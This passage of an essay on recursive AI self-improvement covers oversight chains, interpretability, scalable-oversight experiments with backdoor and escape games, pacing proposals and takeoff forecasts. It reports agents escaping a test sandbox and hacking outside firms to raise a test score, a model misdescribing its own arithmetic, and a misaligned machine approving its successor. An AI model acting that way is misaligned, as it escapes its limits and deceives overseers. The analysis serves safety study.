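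Conitzer describes three levels that the process might reach if it took off. At the first, AI is much better at what it does now, such as hacking and proving theorems. At the second, it acts directly in the physical world but still reasons in terms people can understand. At the third, it conceives of the world in a way people can't grasp, so they couldn't give it useful feedback even if it asked. He compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog may have a preference about dinner, but it won't understand much about the move even after it happens.

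Hall thought that people could eventually understand anything a machine discovered. Conitzer isn't sure, and suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can understand intuitively. Even if Hall is right, people may not have enough time to understand one machine's discoveries before the next machine arrives.

### Looking inside the machine

Engineers can know how they trained a neural network without knowing why it gives a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining the calculations inside the network.

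In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models adds 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimates the answer, another works out the last digit, and the model combines the two. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. A supervisor who relied on that description would have been wrong about how the model did even this simple task.

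In the same research, the methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, a person needed several hours to understand what the methods had found, and they captured only part of the calculation. Researchers have had more than a year to improve the methods, and AI can take over some of the human work. But if people need AI to interpret the results, they also need a reason to trust that AI, which leads back to premise 5.

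Developers can also read the reasoning that models write before answering, but this becomes less useful as the text becomes harder for people to follow.

Some checks don't require complete understanding. A researcher with a reliable method for detecting deception inside a network could use it without knowing how the rest of the network worked. But the gap in understanding appeared before any tenth iteration. People designed the training methods for today's models and still can't explain most of what the models learned.

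### Using each machine to check the next

If people can't check the tenth machine themselves, perhaps the ninth can help them. This is the main hope behind scalable oversight, in which weaker judges, often with AI assistance, supervise stronger systems.

In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, who might miss a flaw in one side's argument unless the other side points it out. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that in recursive reward modelling, models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly powerful systems.

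Some early evidence suggested that people can benefit from an unreliable AI assistant. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions while chatting with an assistant that made mistakes. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one, a problem they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as good as GPT-2, including its mistakes. When the training method also encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, so it had not simply copied its supervisor's errors. But the researchers could measure this only because they had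 the correct answers. The weak model's answers alone would not have shown how well the training had worked. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude agents the same problem of training a strong model with a weak supervisor.

People could repeat the proposal as a chain, checking Machine 1 with help from Machine 0, Machine 2 with help from Machine 1, and so on. If each check independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten checks through Machine 10 are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each check is 99% reliable, the chance that all ten are right is about 90%.

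| Reliability of each check | All 5 hold | All 10 hold | All 20 hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

The checks may well not be independent, in which case the chance that all ten hold could be higher. Suppose all ten use the same method, which works either on all of these machines or on none. If there is a 95% chance that the method works, there is a 95% chance that all ten checks hold.

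The chance could also be lower. Developers who keep changing a machine until it passes a check may remove only the faults that the check can detect. The next machine may then inherit faults that are especially likely to escape the next check. If the first check is 95% reliable and each later one is one percentage point less reliable, the chance that all ten hold is about 37%.

A later check might find a fault that an earlier one missed, and the company could go back and correct it. But if a machine with a bad goal passes its check, it might deliberately approve a successor with the same goal.

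Companies could also use several checks on each machine. Two independent checks that each catch 95% of faults would together miss one fault in 400, and a chain of ten such pairs would work without a miss about 97.5% of the time. A second check with the same blind spot as the first adds nothing. Asimov's four Machines had this problem, since each assumed that the other three were right.

The 95% is the hardest number to obtain. To measure how often a check fails, people need cases where they already know the right answer, and they will have fewer of these as the machines move further beyond human ability.

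### Weaker models against stronger ones

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to estimate this reliability with games between two language models, a "Guard" that supervises and a "Houdini" that tries to defeat the supervision. They rated each model separately in each role, using the same scale as chess. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

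They then fitted lines relating each role's rating to general ability and calculated how well a chain of Guards would do against a final Houdini 400 points above the first Guard.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
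| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

These estimates already use the best number of intermediate steps for each game. Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge choosing at random would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the final Houdini became stronger.

More capable models were not always better at defeating supervision. In Debate and Wargames, skill at supervising rose with general ability, while skill at defeating supervision stayed roughly constant. In Backdoor Code, skill at defeating supervision rose more than skill at supervising, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models, so the result seems less alarming for a future in which AI writes most code.

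The games differ greatly from real supervision. The models tried to deceive because they were instructed to, many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. Engels and colleagues also ran only single steps and multiplied the results to get the figures for chains. They warn that dependence between steps could compound errors or reduce them. The 10% is therefore a poor forecast of how well a real chain would work.

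The model is more useful for showing how the size of each step matters. Suppose a supervisor catches an equally capable adversary 99% of the time, which is an 800-point advantage on this scale, and the final machine is 800 points more capable than the first supervisor. If both skills rise point for point with general ability, the model gives the supervisor a 50% chance of success in a single step. Five equal steps raise the overall chance to 88%, because each supervisor faces a machine only 160 points more capable than itself. Ten steps give 85%, because there are more chances to fail. If the supervisor has no advantage over an equal, intermediate steps don't help.

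A chain of checks is therefore more promising if each machine is a small advance on the last and if supervising is easier than deceiving. Developers have some control over the size of each advance, but whether supervising is easier depends on the task.

Engels and colleagues also calculate a "half-life" for control, assuming that a company repeats the process regularly and that one failure would be permanent. The chance of still having control falls to half after about 13.5 repetitions if each has a 5% chance of failure, and after about 69 if each has a 1% chance.

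Later research has looked for stronger guarantees. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers formal guarantees for an AI agent taking a series of actions. It combines methods for making the agent act cautiously with conformal techniques, which use past results to set an upper limit on future error rates. Such guarantees usually require new cases to resemble the old ones, and the machine after next may not resemble its predecessors. The paper also cites work on when debate still succeeds against "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into so many steps that nobody can find the faulty one.

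### Can a machine prove its successor safe?

A proof could in principle replace this series of uncertain checks. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with a formal description of its own code, hardware, environment and goal. While it works, part of it searches for a proof that some change to its code would serve that goal better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. It makes the change only when it finds such a proof.

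The guarantee depends on how accurately people describe the machine's goal and environment. If they gave it the wrong goal, it would prove that each change served the wrong goal. If they described the environment incorrectly, a valid proof could still support a harmful change.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. Proofs about particular changes may still exist, but a Gödel machine would have to pass over any good change it couldn't prove was good. Finding the proofs is also a practical problem. Yampolskiy groups the Gödel machine with methods that search through every possible program up to some size, which he considers infeasible on real computers.

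Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose Machine 1 may take an action only if it can prove the action safe within a formal system, T. It could build Machine 2, which would follow the same rule but be much better at finding proofs. Machine 1 can't go through Machine 2's future actions one at a time, since many of them will depend on proofs that only Machine 2 can find. It needs a general guarantee:

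If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

T can't provide this guarantee in general, although it looks trivial. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a system like T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", it can already prove S. If T could prove the guarantee for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. A consistent T can provide the guarantee only for actions it can already prove safe. Machine 1 would have to find all those proofs itself, which removes much of the reason for building Machine 2.

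One way around the Löbian obstacle is to give each machine a slightly stronger formal system than its successor's. Machine 0 can then prove that Machine 1's system is sound, and Machine 1 can do the same for Machine 2. Each successor has to use a weaker system, which is odd for a series of improving machines, and the systems can't be weakened indefinitely. But ten successors require only ten such steps, so the obstacle is a more serious problem for an endless series than for a short one.

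Another approach uses probability instead of certainty. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. They proved that it comes to trust its own later probabilities, roughly as a person might trust the opinion they will have after more thought. The procedure is far too slow for practical use, and the proof does not cover trust in a different machine.

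Actual self-improving programs avoid the obstacle by not requiring proof. Zhang and colleagues found that the practical descendants of the Gödel machine all use statistical tests or benchmark scores instead. An engineer can likewise trust a colleague without proof that the colleague reasons soundly, but that trust can be misplaced.

### Automating the research on safety

AI could also help invent better checks. One proposal is automated alignment research, in which AI studies how to give AI good aims. Conitzer says the idea is popular among people in and around the leading companies who care about safety.

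He accepts that AI can help with alignment research but thinks fully automating it is close to a contradiction in terms. Building an AI that does all the alignment research is the last alignment work that people do, and they have to do it without knowing what kind of machine the process will lead to. He also isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated some of the safety failures in recent models, so people seem to learn a good deal by staying involved. If companies are going to start recursive self-improvement anyway, he considers automated alignment research better than nothing.

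Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents in April 2026 supports both sides of this argument. The agents far outperformed two human researchers on an alignment problem, but people could score every attempt at that problem. A project to find out whether a machine has good aims would have no such score.

Conitzer's objection is weaker if people automate only the parts they can check. An AI system may take a long time to find a hidden fault, but people can often confirm the fault quickly once it is found, just as checking a proof is often quicker than finding one. If an AI reviewer reports a backdoor in a program, an engineer can run the code to confirm it, but a report that there is no backdoor is much harder to check.

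## Could rivals and institutions catch up with a leader?

Rivals have so far stayed within months of the leading AI companies, but that lag would matter much more if AI improved faster. Premise 5 is that people can't close the capability gap by using the earlier machines. Those people include competing companies with slightly older models, and the legislators, safety researchers and security teams who have to deal with whatever the newest machine can do.

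### Leads in time and leads in ability

Suppose a follower reaches every level of ability exactly three months after the leader. If ability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.2 times as able as the follower (2^(3/12)). If ability doubles every month, the same three-month lag makes the leader 8 times as able (2³).

| Ability doubles every | Three months behind | Four months behind | Seven months behind |
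|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Six months | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Three months | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Month | 8 | 16 | 128 |

*How many times as able the leader is as the follower.*

An accelerating loop can therefore widen a lead in ability even if the leader does nothing to hold its rivals back. The lead can also vanish if the leader reaches a ceiling, because the follower reaches the same ceiling three months later.

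In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two measures of a follower's lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Suppose the leader was at the follower's level three months ago and has doubled its ability every month since. The backward-looking lag is three months, but if the follower needs three months for each doubling, the forward-looking lag is nine months. Most published lags are backward-looking because forward-looking ones require a forecast.

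### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether one AI project could pull away from the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it likely and called the jump "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his prediction that an AI will become far more intelligent than anything else around within weeks or hours. It could then quickly make technological advances that would take people decades. Hanson agreed that growth might suddenly speed up, but he expected any speedup to be worldwide.

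Yudkowsky's main reason was the feedback loop. Like Solomonoff, he thought Moore's law would have gone faster if the engineers themselves had run on each new generation of chips. He also cited human evolution, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns.

Hanson compared forecasts of an intelligence explosion to business plans in which sales creep along and then shoot up. Such a curve is easy to model, but very few companies ever follow one. According to AI Impacts, he also thinks intelligence depends on having many fairly specific tools, which improve through lots of small advances. In a later post, *How different AGI software*, he argued that software usually comes from many teams that share what they learn, and that if the first human-level AI is developed in the same way,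 no team or firm will be very far ahead.

Much of the disagreement is about whether rivals could copy a leader's advances. Farming and industry spread because people could imitate their neighbours, but chimpanzees couldn't imitate whatever made human brains different. Hanson expected a worldwide jump unless new barriers to sharing were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

So far, AI has spread much as Hanson expected. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in February 2026 scored 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6, and Epoch AI's uncertainty about each score is larger than the differences between them. Hanson's account of intelligence has held up less well, since a single general model can now write code and prove theorems. Yudkowsky has conceded that AI became general sooner than he had argued it would.

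None of this settles whether one project will eventually pull far ahead, because Yudkowsky was predicting what would happen once AI could run the self-improvement loop mostly by itself, and people still direct the research. But his timescale of weeks or hours looks doubtful for today's methods, because developing and training a new model takes months.

### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the followers that outsiders can measure best. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed models for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The open-weight models were on average four months behind, or 8 points on the index. The average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

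The four-month figure is a low estimate of the followers' lag. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag grows to six months. Eight points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The real gap may be wider. Epoch AI notes that open models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. It also notes that companies don't always release their best closed models. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

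The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, but only in hacking. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released that June. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. For open models from the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

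AISI cautioned that this didn't mean open models would soon match the newest closed ones. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so we can't conclude that the gap has widened since July.

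### What helps followers, and what helps a leader

Followers can learn some of what the leader discovered by reading published research and hiring people who have worked for the leader. They can also train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that somebody sent more than 100,000 prompts to Google's Gemini to find out how it works. Anthropic wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, according to Willison (2026), though it says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

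Anyone with enough money can also buy or rent compute, but the leaders have far more of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and Minimax combined. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues consider Z.ai's GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks that Anthropic earns revenue from (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). Copying and published ideas seem to make up for a lot of missing compute.

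They may not make up for it once AI does most of the research, because compute then runs the AI researchers as well as the experiments. In Jones's equation, a laboratory with ten times a rival's compute and equally efficient AI does research about five times as fast if λ, which adjusts for duplicated work, is 0.7.

A leader can also stop others from distilling its best model by keeping the model to itself. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The rest thought it would depend on the company or on government.

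The researchers most often said that a company would want to avoid helping its competitors. Many also pointed out that compute can't serve customers and do research at the same time. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' pay, so a company could gain more by using the model than by renting it out. But a startup founder argued that laboratories need to raise billions of dollars a year and have to show investors growing revenue.

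A company could sell a weaker version of its model and keep the full one for itself. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came from a model it had not released, so outsiders already see the leader's abilities late.

Some of the ways that followers learn also depend on people, who take months to write papers and often years to change jobs. Suppose AI made a leader's research ten times as fast, but the leader's ideas still took four months to reach a follower. The follower would still be four months behind, but in those months the leader would make more than three years' progress at the old pace. AI might also shorten the delay by speeding up copying, but the gap in ability would grow unless the delay shrank by the same factor as the leader's research sped up.

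### Can institutions keep up?

Institutions usually take longer to respond than rivals do. Suppose a legislature needs 18 months to pass a law about a new machine. By then, the leader will have built one more machine if each iteration takes a year, or seven more if each takes ten weeks.

Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI capabilities would advance faster relative to safety research, deliberation within the company and society's ability to understand and respond. He adds that a larger lead would make one company or country more likely to end up with most of the power.

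His argument is more convincing for deliberation than for safety research. People still need time to read evidence, argue and vote, but AI can do some safety research, and the loop could speed that up, at least where people can check the results. A company could also choose to put more of its AI labour into safety, though competition gives it a reason not to.

In computer security, people have already used a weaker AI model against a stronger one. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,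 it didn't*. The weaker model was useful, although the agents had already got in.

Defenders also have to act on their machines' output. A critic in The Next Web's article says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

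A long lag between closed and open models hurts rivals but can help defenders. AISI treats the four to seven months as time for security teams with access to the best closed models to prepare, before anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. If rivals caught up faster, one company would be less likely to dominate, but defenders would have less time to prepare.

### Proposals to pace development

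If institutions can't move fast enough, the leading companies could slow down. On 28 July 2026 their employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it becomes necessary.

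In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz calls the employees' letter the most important open letter in years and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the Hugging Face attack that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

In September the lead lawmakers behind three recent state AI safety laws, which they called the strongest in the country, asked the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Their statement (New York State Assembly, 2026) says that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe, which suggests that they did not expect laws like their own to be enough.

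That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to do the same. Such evaluators may see data that other outsiders can't, but the company can still remove much of it before publication, as METR found at Anthropic that autumn.

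Ord lists several possible restrictions, including pauses at set levels of capability, bans on some approaches to self-improvement and a limit on how much capability may rise each month. The monthly limit would most directly address the leader's growing advantage. If capability could at most double each year, the leader would never be more than about 1.2 times as capable as a rival three months behind.

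Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* summarises the objection that a pause would make AI more dangerous because people learn to defend against misuse through hands-on experience. This is a reasonable argument against a long halt to all research, but a weaker one against a slower pace, which would give defenders longer to practise with each model before the next one arrived.

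Another objection is that rivals would carry on if the leader paused. If a leader four months ahead stopped for four months, its followers could catch up. They might also slow down, since some of their progress comes from copying the leader, but nobody knows how much. Rules that cover only the leaders would also leave out their followers. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

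### Two players and a button

Axios compares the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, although all would prefer that everyone stopped. Conitzer tests the comparison with a game in which two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement.

A player who starts gains 1. Each start also causes expected damage of r to each player. If both start and the damage adds up, each player gets 1 − 2r. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0.

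| Damage | r | Both start | Only you start | Only the other starts | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Both start and both gain |
| Adds up | 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Both start and both lose |
| Adds up | 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Neither starts |
| Doesn't add up | 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Either both start or neither does |

*Payoffs to you. If neither player starts, you get 0.*

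When damage adds up, starting gains a player 1 and does them r in damage, whatever the other player does. A player who cares only about themselves should therefore start if r is below 1, but not if it is above 1. When r is above 1/2, both players are worse off if they both start than if neither does. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Conitzer says that most people he met at a recent AI safety event would put r well above 3/2.

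Conitzer then supposes that a second start adds no damage, perhaps because self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. If the other player has started, you suffer r whatever you do, so you do better to start too and collect the benefit. If the other player has held back and r is 3/2, you do better to hold back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which the players do best by cooperating but each does worst by being the only one to cooperate.

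Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these two extremes. When r is 3/2, the game remains a stag hunt as long as the second start adds less than two-thirds as much damage as the first.

Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt with two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and either could burn the whole house down by lighting one. If one tenant is going to light candles anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. But he finds it odd that sensible people would end up both lighting candles, since the obvious starting point is that neither does. His best explanation is that they used to light tiny candles, which were safe, and kept the habit when the shops had only large ones. AI companies may similarly expect one another to press ahead because they always have.

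In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that trusts its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own, so an agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, a company that trusts its rival's promise has no reason to cheat, so the companies mainly need a way to check on each other. Amodei's outside evaluators could help with that.

The game assumes that both players agree about the risk, but one optimist can change the result. Suppose the damage from each company doesn't add together, and one company thinks r is 1/4 while the other thinks it is 3/2. The optimist starts whatever its rival does, and the pessimist then does better by starting too. Persuading the optimist that the risk is high would therefore do more good than a promise from the pessimist. The game also leaves out any extra reward for starting first, and a company hoping for a decisive lead would see such a reward as a reason to hurry.

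Companies already use AI in their research, so self-improvement has no single starting point, and an agreement not to start it needs a clear line that they promise not to cross. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split on whether governments should set such "red lines", though almost all of them favoured measures to make companies more transparent.

In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with self-improvement. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, from fixing security flaws to deeply understanding how to give advanced AI good aims. One condition was that the resulting AI must not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes. Conitzer thinks the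 suggestions varied so widely because participants had different ideas of what self-improvement would lead to.

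## How fast do researchers expect the change to be?

Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while the median expert on a large 2026 panel predicted human-level AI in 2050. The two groups disagree about how strong the feedback loop will be, but they are also predicting different events, so averaging their dates would be meaningless.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Most current forecasts are moderate on his scale, though people now often call a takeoff of a year or two fast. Forecasters also measure speed in different ways.

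One measure of the speed of change is economic growth. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even that slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, whereas output now takes more than twenty years to double. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model how automated research could make economic growth keep speeding up. In their model, two feedback loops offset diminishing returns, because advances in one field make research in other fields more productive and higher output pays for more research.

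Another measure of speed is how many years' worth of AI progress, at the recent pace, occur in one year. METR used this measure when it found that Anthropic had made roughly two years' progress in one.

The remaining interval is from automated research to superintelligence, and its length depends on the starting point chosen. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model that put full automation of coding at May 2031 and superintelligence at July 2034, a little over three years later. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* reports these headline dates. An AI that can do all the coding may still be poor at choosing experiments, so the interval would be shorter if measured from when AI could do all of AI research.

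A fast takeoff in AI capabilities may not bring equally fast progress in other technology. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI that outperforms people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to take part in an interview study, published in March 2026, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 through papers on recursive self-improvement and related subjects, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

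Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then works more independently and eventually does research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often limits on compute.

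Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers said they had seen repeated arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that the companies have investors to impress, and some participants noted that the strongest believers tend to leave universities for the companies. One academic said that raising the subject could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Because of this self-selection and social pressure, either group's confidence is weak evidence of how fast the change will be.

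The sample is also a poor guide to the whole field. People who have published on self-improvement, or who are willing to spend up to an hour discussing it, probably take it more seriously than most of their colleagues. Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus. A single author identified the themes, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts.

### When will AI do AI research?

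The AI Futures Project made its latest forecast in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the main results. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives his view in *Automating AI Research* (2026), and Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports a target from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June.

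| Who | Event | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can take over AI research | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | AI can take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No pause or agreed pacing |
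| Pachocki | A fully automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target |
| Clark | AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outdoes a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 | It happens before 2100 |

The panel's forecast implies roughly a 40% chance of such AI by 2050, rather than an even chance. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would exist before 2100, and 2050 is the date by which half of that probability falls. The experts answered in April and May, before METR's assessment. Their milestone also covers every office profession, so AI could take over AI research years before reaching it.

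Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki, Clark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, give no probability. They write that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028, and that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within the next few years. They explain in a note that the extrapolation continues the trend in METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every three months since 2024.

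The result depends heavily on which trend continues. If the horizon doubles every three months from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in March 2026, it will reach about four years of full-time work by the end of June 2028. If it doubles every four months, it will reach about ten months of work by then, and if it returns to the older pace of doubling every seven months, it will reach about six weeks.

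### What would happen after that?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how much progress better software alone could produce once AI takes over AI research. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Their estimates depend on how much full automation speeds up research at first, the returns to research, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

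The last of these is mostly guesswork. Davidson asked various people how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's, and had others review the results. In an online discussion of the paper, he agreed that the true uncertainty about this limit is much wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The 20% may therefore be too low even if the rest of the model is right.

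Chan and colleagues also start from full automation, and estimate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In their supplement, they assume that better software first takes 4.5 months to double training efficiency, the current rate, and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast.

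The 76% comes from the difference between λ and β in Jones's equation. Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas modellers usually keep λ at 1 or below. With the same returns to research (λ/β), the pace would take about 23 months to increase tenfold if λ were 1, and about 32 months if it were 0.7. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, and fully automating research would probably bring an immediate jump.

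### Four routes at once

Most of these forecasts concentrate on the self-improvement loop. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe it as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They use "superintelligence" to mean a system more capable than a large organisation of people. The other three routes are scaling up existing methods, finding new ones, and getting large groups of AI systems to work together.

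Several routes to progress can operate at once and reinforce one another. Cheaper computing allows bigger training runs and larger groups of AI systems that can look for new methods. Progress could therefore be fast even if the self-improvement loop is weak.

Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast the resources behind all four routes are growing. Each year, computing hardware gets about 1.5 times better for the same money, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains increase "effective compute" about tenfold a year. If that lasted ten years, effective compute would be 10 billion times today's level. They expect that even if spending stopped growing, the cost of running a given AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

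The researchers can't say how much ability would increase if effective compute grew tenfold each year. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, ability rises by the same amount every year. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it rises tenfold a year. Recursive self-improvement could make growth faster still, but they expect limits of some kind to slow it eventually, producing an S-shaped curve. They also doubt that human-level AI would bring one great upheaval, and think a series of upheavals may be more likely.

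### Why forecasters disagree

Estimates of the returns to research range from below one to above one, so people can accept the same equations and data and still disagree about whether the self-improvement loop will speed up or fade.

Researchers also disagree about bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it has no confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

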